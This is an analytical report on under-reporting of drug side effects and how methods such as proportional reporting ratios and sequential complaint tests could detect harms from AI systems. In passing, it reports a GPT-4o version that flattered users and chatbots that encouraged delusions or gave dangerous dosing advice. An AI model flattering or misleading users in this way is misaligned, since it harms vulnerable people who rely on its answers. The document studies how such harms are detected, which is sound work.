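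Magavern, Megase and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports*, counted 1,345,712 British Yellow Card reports of suspected side effects between 1963 and 2024. Health professionals filed 80% of them, patients or carers filed 16%, and the other 4% came from both. A third of all reports reached the regulator through drug companies.

Regulators treat these reports as grounds for a hypothesis, because many illnesses that follow a dose would have happened anyway. The FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* explains that the drug is a more likely cause when the illness is very uncommon and begins soon after the first dose. In such cases, a few reports can be enough for regulators to act. In 2000, the FDA received four reports of a serious bone marrow condition within four months of approving the antibiotic Zyvox, and the drug's label soon carried a warning.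 A single report of paralysis after rib surgery led to a label change for a product used to stop bleeding, because the product could swell and press on the spinal cord. The FDA rarely removes a product from the market, according to its *MedWatch, Your Report Can Make a Difference*. More often it changes the label, restricts use or issues a warning.

Passive reporting worked in these cases because the harm was so unusual that a few reports stood out. A wrongly refused benefit claim is much harder to spot this way because refusals are common and wrongful refusals are hard to tell from correct ones.

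### How many side effects go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had looked intensively for side effects, so the number found could be compared with the number that reached a reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, which means reporting rates differed ninefold, from 18% down to 2%. Some of this difference must come from the studies' methods, but if even half of it is real, two equally risky drugs could produce very different numbers of reports.

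Seriousness made less difference than one might expect.

| Side effects studied | Median share unreported |
|---|---|
| All, in general practice | 95% |
| More serious or severe, in general practice | 80% |
| More serious or severe, in hospitals | 95% |
| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs | 85% |

The first three rows are based on only five studies each, and the last on 19. In general practice, serious side effects were about four times as likely to be reported as side effects overall (20% against 5%). In hospitals, serious side effects were no more likely to be reported than side effects overall.

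Later estimates are similar. In 2019 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), estimated in its *Yellow Card* that 10% of serious reactions and 2% to 4% of others are reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites two studies of severe skin reactions that found very different reporting rates. In Canada, the national scheme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Such reactions are hard to overlook, so the gap probably has more to do with local reporting habits than with whether staff noticed the harm.

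Underreporting of side effects can lead to deaths as well as inaccurate data. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* warns that underreporting could delay the decision to withdraw a dangerous drug.

### Why clinicians stay silent

In 1976 the British drug-safety researcher W. H. W. Inman published a list, later known as the "seven deadly sins", of reasons why doctors do not report side effects. Later researchers added to the list, and versions of it differ. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies that looked for these reasons among doctors, pharmacists, nurses and others.

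| Reason | Studies that found it | Typical share of respondents in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy, including lack of time | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency: only safe drugs reach the market | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence: fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity: nobody can be sure the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
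| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference: one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |
| Confidentiality | 9% | 13% |
| Ambition to publish the cases oneself | 3% | 16% |

The percentages in the first column are shares of studies, not of respondents. Ignorance appeared in 86% of the studies, but only about 38% of respondents in those studies gave it as a reason.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies, 65, suggests. Most were one-off surveys, and none described the people who had declined to answer. Only three compared clinicians who had reported a side effect with clinicians who had not. Doctors may find it easier to say they were busy than to admit they feared a lawsuit, so their stated reasons, like those of crime victims who say the police could not help, may not be the full explanation. García-Abeijon and colleagues write that training could reduce ignorance and complacency,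 but that the extra reporting it produces declines over time.

A small Finnish survey suggests that a clinician's opinion of the patient, which is not among the reasons in the table, can also affect reporting. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 50 professionals, 39 of them pharmacists, explained why they had not always reported side effects. Two-thirds said the side effect was already known, but the free-text answers included "patient's suspicion was not credible". The survey did not ask which patients the professionals doubted. If clinicians more often doubt people who have psychiatric diagnoses or use illegal drugs, their side effects will go unreported more often, even when these patients complain as readily as everyone else.

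Confidentiality was a rare reason for underreporting overall, but it could matter a lot to some patients. A report about an HIV drug shows that the patient probably has HIV, while a report about an antibiotic reveals very little.

### Who is missing from the reports

*Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting in the USA* (Muñoz, Dal Pan and colleagues, 2024) examined reports that consumers sent directly to the FDA between 2011 and 2015. Over those five years, US counties in the lowest quarter for reporting had 5.5 or fewer reports per 100,000 residents, while those in the highest quarter had more than 17.6. The study then used a regression to estimate how reporting varied with each county characteristic, holding the others, including the number of prescriptions, constant.

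The published results are rate ratios for a one-point change. The ratio for the share of residents who are not proficient in English is 0.978, so a share ten percentage points higher is associated with about 20% fewer reports (0.978¹⁰ = 0.80). The table converts the other results in the same way. The income row assumes the study used natural logarithms.

| Difference between two counties | Difference in reports per resident |
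|---|---|
| Twice the household income | 56% more |
| 10 points more residents aged 65 or over | 27% more |
| 10 points more residents not proficient in English | 20% fewer |
| 10 points more American Indian or Alaska Native residents | 9% fewer |
| 50 points more residents in rural areas | 10% fewer |

These results describe counties, so they cannot show which residents did not report. A county with many American Indian residents may produce few reports because everyone there lives far from a doctor. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills adds that only about 30% of the direct reports included an address. The study also did not count how many side effects occurred, so a low reporting rate could in principle mean less harm, though that seems unlikely for poor and rural counties. The FDA's *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting* describes many of the underreporting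 populations as vulnerable and warns that the agency may miss safety signals that affect them. However, counties with more uninsured people had slightly higher reporting rates nationally, although in Texas some of the lowest-reporting areas had many uninsured residents.

The split of reports by sex is just as hard to interpret. Women account for 57% of the Yellow Card reports that Magavern and colleagues counted and men for 38%, while the rest don't record the patient's sex. Women might take more medicines, have more side effects from them, or report a larger share of the side effects they have.

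Reports that hospital staff file may miss fewer people. *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* examined 2,405 safety reports about obstetric and gynaecological patients at one US hospital. Asian patients made up 4.3% of the reports, compared with the 5.5% expected from their share of the population, but most other racial and ethnic groups showed no significant difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because more harm and less reporting can cancel out in the number of reports, as they did for Hispanic crime victims under Secure Communities.

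Often even this comparison is impossible, because the records omit race. Burstein and Maibach (2026), in *Communicating dermatologic drug safety*, looked up dapsone, a drug for leprosy and other skin diseases, in the American and British systems. The FDA's public dashboard gave no race or ethnicity for any of its 4,793 dapsone reports. In Britain, 378 of the 497 reports that came directly from patients and professionals (76%) lacked this information, partly because the MHRA began collecting it routinely only in 2010. People filing reports may still leave it out, according to the MHRA's *Freedom of information request on data pertaining to reported reactions and deaths*. Only five of the 497 reports identified the patient as Black or Black British African, and three as Asian. This gap is serious for dapsone because the drug is more likely to destroy red blood cells in people with an inherited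 enzyme deficiency that is more common among those of African, Asian and Mediterranean descent.

Race is fairly easy to record. None of these studies covers immigration status, sex work or illegal drug use, which patients have more reason to hide.

### How publicity changes the count

Reporting rates also change over time. *Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour*, which examined 14 years of Yellow Card reports, lists influences on reporting besides harm, including how new a drug is, bad media coverage and official safety warnings. Extra reporting after a warning is called notoriety bias.

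Suppose a drug harms 1,000 people a year and 5% of them report it, resulting in 50 reports. If a newspaper story raises the reporting rate to 20%, there will be 200 reports the next year from the same amount of harm. Some readers will also blame the drug for unrelated illnesses, so the report-to-incidence ratio, which includes false reports, will rise above 20%.

The MHRA warns against applying its estimated reporting rates of 10% and 2% to 4% to COVID-19 vaccines, because public awareness of the Yellow Card scheme was high during the pandemic. Reporting can also fall for no obvious reason. Reports from British health professionals doubled between 2009 and 2017, but in 2018 community pharmacists sent 14% fewer and family doctors 4% fewer. Neither change is good evidence that the safety of medicines changed.

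Publicity about a stigmatized harm probably brings in true reports as well as false ones, because people learn that others have had the same experience. A jump in reports of chatbot delusions after a magazine feature could mean that sufferers and their relatives had recognised the problem. The count alone would not distinguish better recognition from a real increase in delusions or from imitation.

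### The proportional reporting ratio

To calculate a drug's risk from reports, a regulator would need to know how many people take it and what share of those harmed file a report. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) requires neither figure. It compares the mix of harms in one product's reports with the mix in reports about other products. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the method with Yellow Card data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, liken it to the proportional mortality ratio, an old epidemiological measure calculated from deaths.

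The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a regulator collects reports about chatbots, and one category of harm is dangerous advice about drug doses. If people reported this harm as readily as any other, the regulator would receive these reports about a chatbot called X and its competitors:

| | Dangerous dosing advice | All other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 |
| Other chatbots | *c* = 50 | *d* = 4,950 |

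PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (20/200) / (50/5,000) = 0.10/0.01 = 10

Dosing advice's share of reports is ten times as large for X as for its competitors, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 10. By the usual rule of thumb, a signal requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and here it is about 111.

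If people are ashamed to report this harm and only a fifth of the reports arrive, the result depends on whose reports are missing.

| Reports of dosing advice that arrive | *a* | *c* | PRR | Chi-squared | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20 | 50 | 10 | 111 | Yes |
| A fifth, for every chatbot | 4 | 10 | 10.8 | 19 | Yes |
| A fifth for X, all for the others | 4 | 50 | 2.2 | 1.4 | No |

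In the second row, the PRR is (4/184) / (10/4,960), or 10.8. Losing four-fifths of the reports hardly changes it, because the loss affects X and its competitors alike. It rises slightly because the missing reports also reduce each total, and they made up a larger share of X's total. In the third row, the PRR is (4/184) / (50/5,000), or 2.2. That still exceeds 2, but chance could easily explain four reports, so this is not a signal under the rule.

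A close relative of the PRR makes the reason clearer. The reporting odds ratio, which Rothman and colleagues prefer, is *ad*/*bc*. Without any silence it is (20 × 4,950)/(180 × 50) = 11. If each cell of the table has its own reporting rate *r*, then

observed ratio = ratio with full reporting × (*r*ₐ × *r*_d) / (*r*_b × *r*_c)

Shame about a harm lowers *r*ₐ and *r*_c by the same factor, and reluctance to complain about a product at all lowers *r*ₐ and *r*_b by the same factor. In both cases, the factor cancels out of the ratio. The ratio changes only when people are especially unlikely to report one harm from one product. If *r*ₐ is one-fifth and the other rates are 1, the ratio falls from 11 to 2.2.

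This could happen if X were popular with people who use illegal drugs, while people asked its competitors mainly about prescribed medicines. Unlike its competitors' users, X's users would then have to admit to a crime to report bad dosing advice. They might still complain freely about billing errors and offensive replies, so the regulator would receive plenty of reports about X but hardly any about its most dangerous fault.

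Underreporting delays detection even when it cancels out of the ratio. If reports about X's dosing advice arrived evenly at 20 a year, the third would come after about two months. At four a year, it would take nine months, and the company might have replaced the model by then. For a rarer harm, a third report might never arrive.

The PRR also can't produce a signal if every chatbot encourages delusions equally often, because the ratio for each will be about 1. Publicity about a competitor can hide a problem too. If news coverage of another chatbot's dosing advice raised *c* from 50 to 500, X's PRR would drop from 10 to 1.1 even though X had not changed. *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (Dauner, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that giving every report the same weight can mask signals, and calculates the ratio within subgroups instead. That would help with a harm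 that mainly affects one group, as the vaccine myocarditis did, but only if the reports record who belongs to the group.

False alarms are common as well. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals in the British reports for 1996 to 1998. About 70% were known side effects, and another 13% were probably due to the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, about 82 signals, needed further investigation. Chatbot reports would also include false alarms caused by users' existing conditions, because a chatbot that attracts people in crisis will receive more reports about suicide even if its answers are no worse than its competitors'.

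Regulators still find the method useful because it needs few resources and helps them decide where to look first. EMA, the European medicines regulator, built the PRR into its system for screening reports. In its guidance, EMA calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting", a term that does not imply that the medicine caused the side effect.

### What carries over to AI

The PRR requires only two facts from each report, the product and the type of harm. For a medicine, both are usually easy to supply. A drug has a name on the box, a dose and often a prescriber who knows what the patient took. Regulators also code side effects with a shared medical dictionary, so reports that describe the same reaction in different words are counted together. There is no dictionary of AI harms that all regulators use. One person may report "addiction" to a chatbot and another "emotional dependency",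 which would split one problem into two categories.

People harmed by an AI system often cannot name it. A tenant rejected by screening software may know only the landlord's name. If the same software rejects 20 tenants and each reports a different landlord, the record will show 20 landlords with one report each, and none will reach the threshold of three reports.

AI systems also change without notice, whereas a tablet's ingredients stay the same from year to year. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users lasted about a week. An analyst who pooled a year of reports about ChatGPT would mix reports from that week with 51 weeks of reports about other versions. An exact date on each report would help if the company also published when it changed the model.

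The most important thing AI harm reporting lacks, compared with medicine, may be the prescriber. Doctors and pharmacists see many patients, so they can notice patterns that no single patient could and report them without naming anyone. Most chatbot users have no one in that role. Welfare advisers, teachers, defence lawyers and clinic staff could notice and report some harms for people who are afraid to complain themselves. Officials who run an automated benefit system also see many cases, but they work for the agency that would be at fault.

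Chatbot companies keep records of use, so they can count conversations and often search them, whereas a drug maker does not know when a patient takes a tablet. These companies could therefore supply the exposure figures that medicine regulators have to estimate from prescriptions, but not the reporting rate.

Medical reporting schemes already cover a few AI systems. *About the Yellow Card scheme* lists apps and artificial intelligence among the healthcare products the British scheme covers. Coverage is less certain for general chatbots that people ask for medical advice.

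### Proposals for adverse-event reporting on AI

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of these schemes for AI, drawing on 11 existing US reporting systems and 21 studies of how well such systems work. It recommends that government agencies collect AI reports in two tiers. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, while users and other organisations could voluntarily report less severe harms. Where possible, reports would go through agencies that already have a reporting system, and researchers would have access to anonymized data.

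Gailmard and colleagues would start with narrow reporting duties because vague or broad ones produce a flood of poor reports, among which officials can miss the serious ones. They expect regulators to widen the categories later. Until then, reporting a closed payment account or a biased screening decision would probably be voluntary. Medicine's experience with voluntary reporting is discouraging, since the median reporting rate for side effects is 6% even though trained professionals do much of the reporting. Gailmard and colleagues concede that a narrow scope could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms, and add that existing risks such as bias remain important.

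Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that reports cannot show the size of a risk without figures on use. Access to companies' usage statistics would help with this. They acknowledge too that people can report only what they recognise as a harm, and suggest clear criteria and simple forms. These would do little to help a tenant who never learns that software was involved.

Their proposal emphasizes protection for reporters. One model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs separately from the aviation regulator. It lets pilots report their own mistakes anonymously and protects them from penalties such as losing their licence. An undocumented migrant would instead need a promise that the report will never reach the immigration authorities, and a benefit claimant would need to know that complaining could not affect the next payment. Protection from lawsuits, which several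 of the medical schemes offer doctors, would be of little use to either.

Another of their models is RADAR, a US project in which academic researchers have investigated suspicious cases of drug harm themselves since 1998. They found side effects of cancer drugs and blood thinners that both clinical trials and passive reporting had missed, sometimes faster than the FDA did. A similar team for AI could follow up a single odd complaint from a legal clinic instead of waiting for two more.

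As of 2025, Congress had not passed a law setting up such a system. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more capacity to respond to AI incidents, but Gailmard and colleagues point out that it did not call for adverse-event reporting.

Whoever builds a reporting system for AI harms should be careful about letting each company run its own complaint form. If a company made one embarrassing harm hard to report, by leaving it off a menu or asking for the full conversation log, it would lower *a* for its own product and leave *c* unchanged. This is the one kind of underreporting that the PRR cannot correct, so the company would look safer. A common form, with the same questions about every product, would remove this source of uneven reporting.

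## Statistical tests on individual complaints about one AI system

An organisation that receives complaints about only one product cannot use the proportional reporting ratio, which compares products, but it can compare groups of people. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* describes a way to do this while complaints are still arriving. Suppose a housing charity collects complaints about one tenant-screening program. Each complaint gives the sender's age, sex and ethnicity, and the charity knows the make-up of the screened population by these characteristics. After every complaint, the charity checks whether any group's share of the complaints is larger than its share of the people screened.

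### From complaints to relative risk

Dividing a group's report share by its population share shows how overrepresented the group is. If women over 65 make up 10% of applicants and send 20% of the complaints, they are overrepresented by a factor of 2. The charity chooses a factor, β, in advance and tests whether the group's report share is more than β times its population share.

A group can be overrepresented among complaints because it suffers more harm or because it complains more readily. To separate the two, the paper defines the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports from a group divided by the number of harms in it. Unlike a reporting rate, this ratio includes false reports. If 100 people in a group suffer harm, 10 of them report it, and 5 unharmed people also send reports, the reporting rate is 10% but the report-to-incidence ratio is 0.15.

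Multiplying a harm rate by this ratio gives the number of reports per person:

reports per person in the group = group's harm rate × group's ratio

reports per person overall = overall harm rate × average ratio

Dividing the group's equation by the overall one gives

report share / population share = relative risk × (group's ratio / average ratio)

where relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the overall harm rate. The charity can observe the left-hand side but neither term on the right. To learn anything about relative risk, it has to assume a limit on how readily any group reports.

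The paper's example assumes that no group's reporting rate is more than 1.25 times the average, and the test shows that one group is overrepresented by a factor of at least 1.75. That group's relative risk must then be at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than average. The charity can conclude this without knowing any group's reporting rate, but it cannot use the complaints to confirm the 1.25 assumption.

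The paper also shows how to estimate the harm rate itself, under stronger assumptions. Suppose unharmed members of a group report as often as the average person in the whole population, and harmed members report twice as often. If the group's share of reports is 1.5 times its share of the population, then (1.5 − 1)/(2 − 1), or half, of its members have suffered harm.

### Checking after every complaint

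An analyst who repeats an ordinary significance test after each complaint will sooner or later get a false alarm, because every look gives chance another opportunity. The paper avoids this with a method that resembles gambling. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next complaint will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's report share were exactly β times its population share. After each complaint,

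new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (*x* − β × population share)]

Here *x* is 1 if the complaint came from the group and 0 otherwise. The bet size, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it after each complaint based on the earlier ones.

If a group makes up 10% of the population, β is 2 and λ is 1, each complaint from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends 20% of the complaints, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler's expected profit is zero. If it sends 40%, the stake typically grows by about 11% per complaint.

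The alarm sounds when a stake reaches the number of groups divided by α, the highest chance of a false alarm that the analyst will accept. With 29 groups and an α of 10%, that is $290. If the game is fair or favors the house, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290, however long they play. With 29 gamblers, the chance that any of them does it by luck is at most 29/290, or 10%. The analyst can therefore check the stakes after every complaint and stop whenever the alarm sounds.

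In this example, the stake would reach $290 after about 56 complaints. A real test would take longer because it starts with small bets. If the analyst had tested only this group, the target would have been $10, and the stake would have reached it after about 23 complaints. Testing more groups therefore requires more complaints, but the number grows slowly. Going from 29 groups to 58 would add only about seven.

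### The vaccine and mortgage experiments

The paper first applied the method to myocarditis cases after COVID-19 vaccination, using reports to the US vaccine safety system in the order they arrived. It divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and took population shares from government figures on who had been vaccinated. It set α at 10% and β at 2, on the assumption that no group files false reports at more than twice the average rate of reporting. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. With β at 3, it flagged them after 80 reports, on April 5. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed on May 8, after 241 reports. Regulators authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds only on May 10, so few boys in that age group could have had one earlier.

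The order of the reports affects the result, so the paper also gives results for 100 shuffles. In about 80 of them, the betting test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports.

The test might therefore have saved time, but doctors had already partly answered the question the experiment started from. Someone had to choose myocarditis from all the possible side effects, and case reports from early 2021 would have been the reason for that choice. The vaccine system also requires manufacturers and health professionals to report certain events, and myocarditis is not stigmatized. The paper could not test for racial differences because the reports did not record race.

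The mortgage experiment was harder. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest US lenders. Journalists had already found racial disparities in this data. The paper counted applicants as harmed if they were refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and it divided applicants into 115 groups by combination of race, sex and age. Nobody had collected complaints about these decisions, so the paper simulated complaints, with each refused applicant's chance of complaining depending on their finances.

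| Finances of refused applicant | Healthier applicants complain more | Everyone complains | Healthier applicants complain less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (harmed) | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Manageable | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Unmanageable | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Struggling | 10% | 100% | 90% |

The next table gives the average number of complaints before the betting test's first alarm, over 100 random orderings.

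| β | Healthier complain more | Everyone complains | Healthier complain less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the wait 11 to 26 times as long. (In one of the 100 orderings behind the figure of 16,425, the test raised no alarm within 40,000 complaints.) The test has to distinguish a group's actual overrepresentation from β, which takes many more complaints as the two get closer.

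The groups that the betting test flagged first had suffered more harm, with average relative risks between 1.65 and 1.98. A faster test, which relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large numbers of reports, did worse. With β at 1.6 and healthier applicants complaining less, it flagged a group after 271 complaints on average, but the flagged groups had an average relative risk of only 1.05. They had sent many complaints because their members had poor finances, which made people complain more in the simulation.

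In these simulations, an applicant's likelihood of complaining depended on financial health, not stigma, so a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same finances were equally likely to complain. The experiment therefore shows that the test can work despite many mistaken complaints, but not how it performs when members of the harmed group are afraid to complain.

### Real complaints about AI systems

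*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes permanent complaint systems that could use methods like this one. People affected by a particular AI system would report their experiences, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a charity or a regulator. A developer can fix the fault but may prefer to ignore it, while an outsider can only apply pressure and may run out of money. The paper reports no known mechanism of this kind for AI in mainstream use as of June 2026.

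Collecting complaints isn't enough if nobody combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned and requires a reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but the paper could find no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from such patterns. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, produced statistics that helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

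One hospital system has collected real complaints about an AI product. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' comments on software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical notes. Over 16 months, the doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 consultations, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, while one sent 151 comments, almost a third of the total. Of the comments related to safety, 18.5% concerned medication errors, such as wrong doses, and 17.2% concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often.

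The betting test assumes that each complaint is an independent draw, and these comments clearly were not. If the hospital had treated sleep patients as a group, one diligent doctor could have set off the alarm by filing many complaints. Counting each complainant once would prevent this, but the administrator would need to know who sent each complaint, and people afraid of exposure may refuse to reveal that. It could also discard good evidence, because 30 complaints filed by a legal clinic for 30 frightened clients look much like 30 complaints from one person.

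Dai and colleagues add that many doctors correct a mistake without commenting on it, so a lack of comments does not mean the notes were safe.

People also complain without filling in a form. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or becoming emotionally attached to it, began to increase soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper's proposed monitoring method could have detected the increase by October 2024, about six months before the delusions and flattery described earlier became widely known.

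This comparison is over time, so it doesn't require anyone to reveal which group they belong to. But attachment is not itself harm, and people tend to post about what strikes them as new or upsetting, so posts can increase faster than use. Dai and colleagues also note that Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. The forum could give early warning of a problem that affects such people, but a similar problem among elderly migrants might not appear in its posts at all.

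### When the harmed group stays silent

The equation for relative risk shows how the test fails when a harmed group underreports. Suppose a group's relative risk is 3 and its report-to-incidence ratio is 0.3 times the average. Its overrepresentation is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so it sends fewer complaints than its population share would predict. With β above 1, the alarm can sound only by chance, and the imaginary gambler tends to lose money as more complaints arrive. Group B in the opening section would have an even lower overrepresentation of 0.5.

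A group's overrepresentation exceeds β only if its ratio, compared with the average, is larger than β divided by its relative risk.

| Relative risk | Smallest ratio the test can detect, β = 1.2 | Smallest ratio the test can detect, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

With β at 2, the test misses a group that suffers three times the average harm if the group's ratio of reports to harms is two-thirds of the average or lower. The surveys of discrimination and image abuse do not establish how large such reporting gaps usually are, but a gap of a third would not be surprising.

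If the test flags a group that underreports, the group's situation is worse than it looks. Suppose a group is overrepresented among complaints by a factor of 1.5, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is half the average. Its relative risk is then 3. An analyst who assumed the ratio was at most 1.25 times the average would correctly conclude that the relative risk was at least 1.2, but might then give the case low priority. If the test doesn't flag a group, that is no evidence that the group is safe.

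Underreporting by one group can also make another look disproportionately harmed. Suppose two groups each make up half the population and suffer equal harm, but one reports a tenth as often as the other. The group that reports more will send 91% of the complaints, about 1.8 times its share of the population. A test with β at 1.2 would flag the wrong group, because this ratio is far above the assumed ceiling of 1.25 times the average.

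Many stigmatized groups are small, and small groups face a further delay even if they report as readily as everyone else. In the earlier example, a group with 10% of the population and 40% of the complaints set off the alarm after about 56 complaints. A group with 1% of the population and 4% of the complaints is just as overrepresented, but would set it off only after about 715. By then the smaller group would have sent about 29 complaints, compared with 22 for the larger group, so most of the difference is time spent waiting for its members' complaints to arrive.

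The test cannot be run for some stigmatized groups, because it requires knowing which complaints come from the group and what share of the people exposed to the system belong to it. Few landlords know how many of their applicants are undocumented or sell sex, and asking on a complaint form would deter those same people from complaining. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* points out that groups need not be demographic, and gives the example of everyone who received the same batch of a medicine. A welfare charity could likewise group complaints by benefit office, form language, or software version. If most of a city's asylum seekers use one office, an excess of complaints from that office might reveal a harm to them without anyone having to state their status.

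An analyst with good outside evidence of underreporting can also lower β, and the betting method allows values below 1. If a survey shows that a group's ratio is at most 0.3 times the average, an analyst looking for a relative risk of 2 should set β for that group at 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. But if the survey is wrong and the group's ratio is really 0.6 times the average, the test could flag the group even though it suffered only slightly more than average harm.

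### Estimating reporting without a record of every harm

New York residents use the city's 311 line to report problems such as fallen trees. Two studies of these complaints estimated differences in reporting without a separate record of which problems had occurred.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports. The first report of a damaged tree proves that the damage exists, so any wait for the next report reflects how quickly people report it. In its simplest form, the estimate is

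reports per day = further reports / days observed after the first report

with both totals taken over all the incidents of one kind in one place. The average delay between the damage and the first report is 1 divided by this figure.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have ten reported trees, and the city counts further reports about each tree for ten days. Residents of one neighbourhood send 20 further reports, or 0.2 per tree per day, which implies an average delay of 5 days before the first report. Residents of the other send 5, or 0.05 per tree per day, which implies a delay of 20 days. A count of incidents would not show this difference, because both neighbourhoods have ten trees on the city's list.

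Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. It adjusted for the type of damage and the condition of the tree.

| Problem | Average delay before first report, Manhattan | Average delay before first report, Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Damage from roots | 111 days | 221 days |

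Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as quickly as others. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster. The city's delays added to residents' delays, so the most dangerous problems typically took 2 days to resolve in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. The parks department is considering sending inspectors to places that report slowly, and giving priority to the problems that probably began earliest instead of those reported earliest.

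The method depends on several people independently reporting the same problem. Liu and colleagues say that it does not easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people who might report are likely to talk to each other. Most of the AI harms that stigmatized people conceal are even more private. If a payment company's software closes a sex worker's account, she may be the only person who knows, in which case there will be at most one report and no duplicates to count.

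A few AI harms are public enough that many people can report the same case. For example, if many people see the same sexual deepfake on a website, the site could use their reports to estimate how long such videos stay up before anyone complains. That estimate would describe the viewers' behaviour, but would not show whether the woman in the video felt able to come forward.

An analyst could also treat a fault in the software, rather than each person's loss, as the incident. If one faulty rule wrongly refuses 500 benefit claims, every complaint about the rule is then a duplicate. The method would estimate how quickly people report faults, and a welfare agency could compare offices or types of claimant. It still would not give a reporting rate, because two complaints a week could come from 1,000 harmed people who seldom complain or from 50 who often do. It is also doubtful that the complaints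 are independent, since campaigns such as Not My Debt exist to bring complainants together. Even this limited use would require agencies to link complaints about the same fault and keep the date of each, instead of closing later ones as repeats.

*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses neighbouring districts instead of duplicate reports. If a district sends no reports after a storm but all its neighbours report flooding, it probably flooded too. The model jointly estimates the chance that each district flooded, which depends on its neighbours, and the chance that a flooded district sends a report, which depends on its population, income, racial makeup and similar characteristics. It assumes no reports are false.

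The estimated chance that a flooded district reports ranged from about 10% to about 90%, so a missing report is much stronger evidence against a flood in some districts than in others. If the neighbours' reports put the chance of a flood in one district at 80% and the district then sends no report, how far that estimate should fall depends on how likely the district is to report a flood.

chance of a flood given silence = 0.8 × (1 − *r*) / [0.8 × (1 − *r*) + 0.2]

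If a district has probability *r* = 0.9 of reporting a flood, hearing no report lowers the chance that it flooded to 29%. If *r* is 0.1, the chance is still 78%, so the city learns almost nothing from the lack of a report.

Agostini and colleagues fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours after Hurricane Ida in 2021, when 177 of New York's 2,221 census tracts had reported a flood. They then predicted which tracts would report over the following days. The model scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for two methods that ignored underreporting. Averaged over three storms, the estimated chance of a report was 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents.

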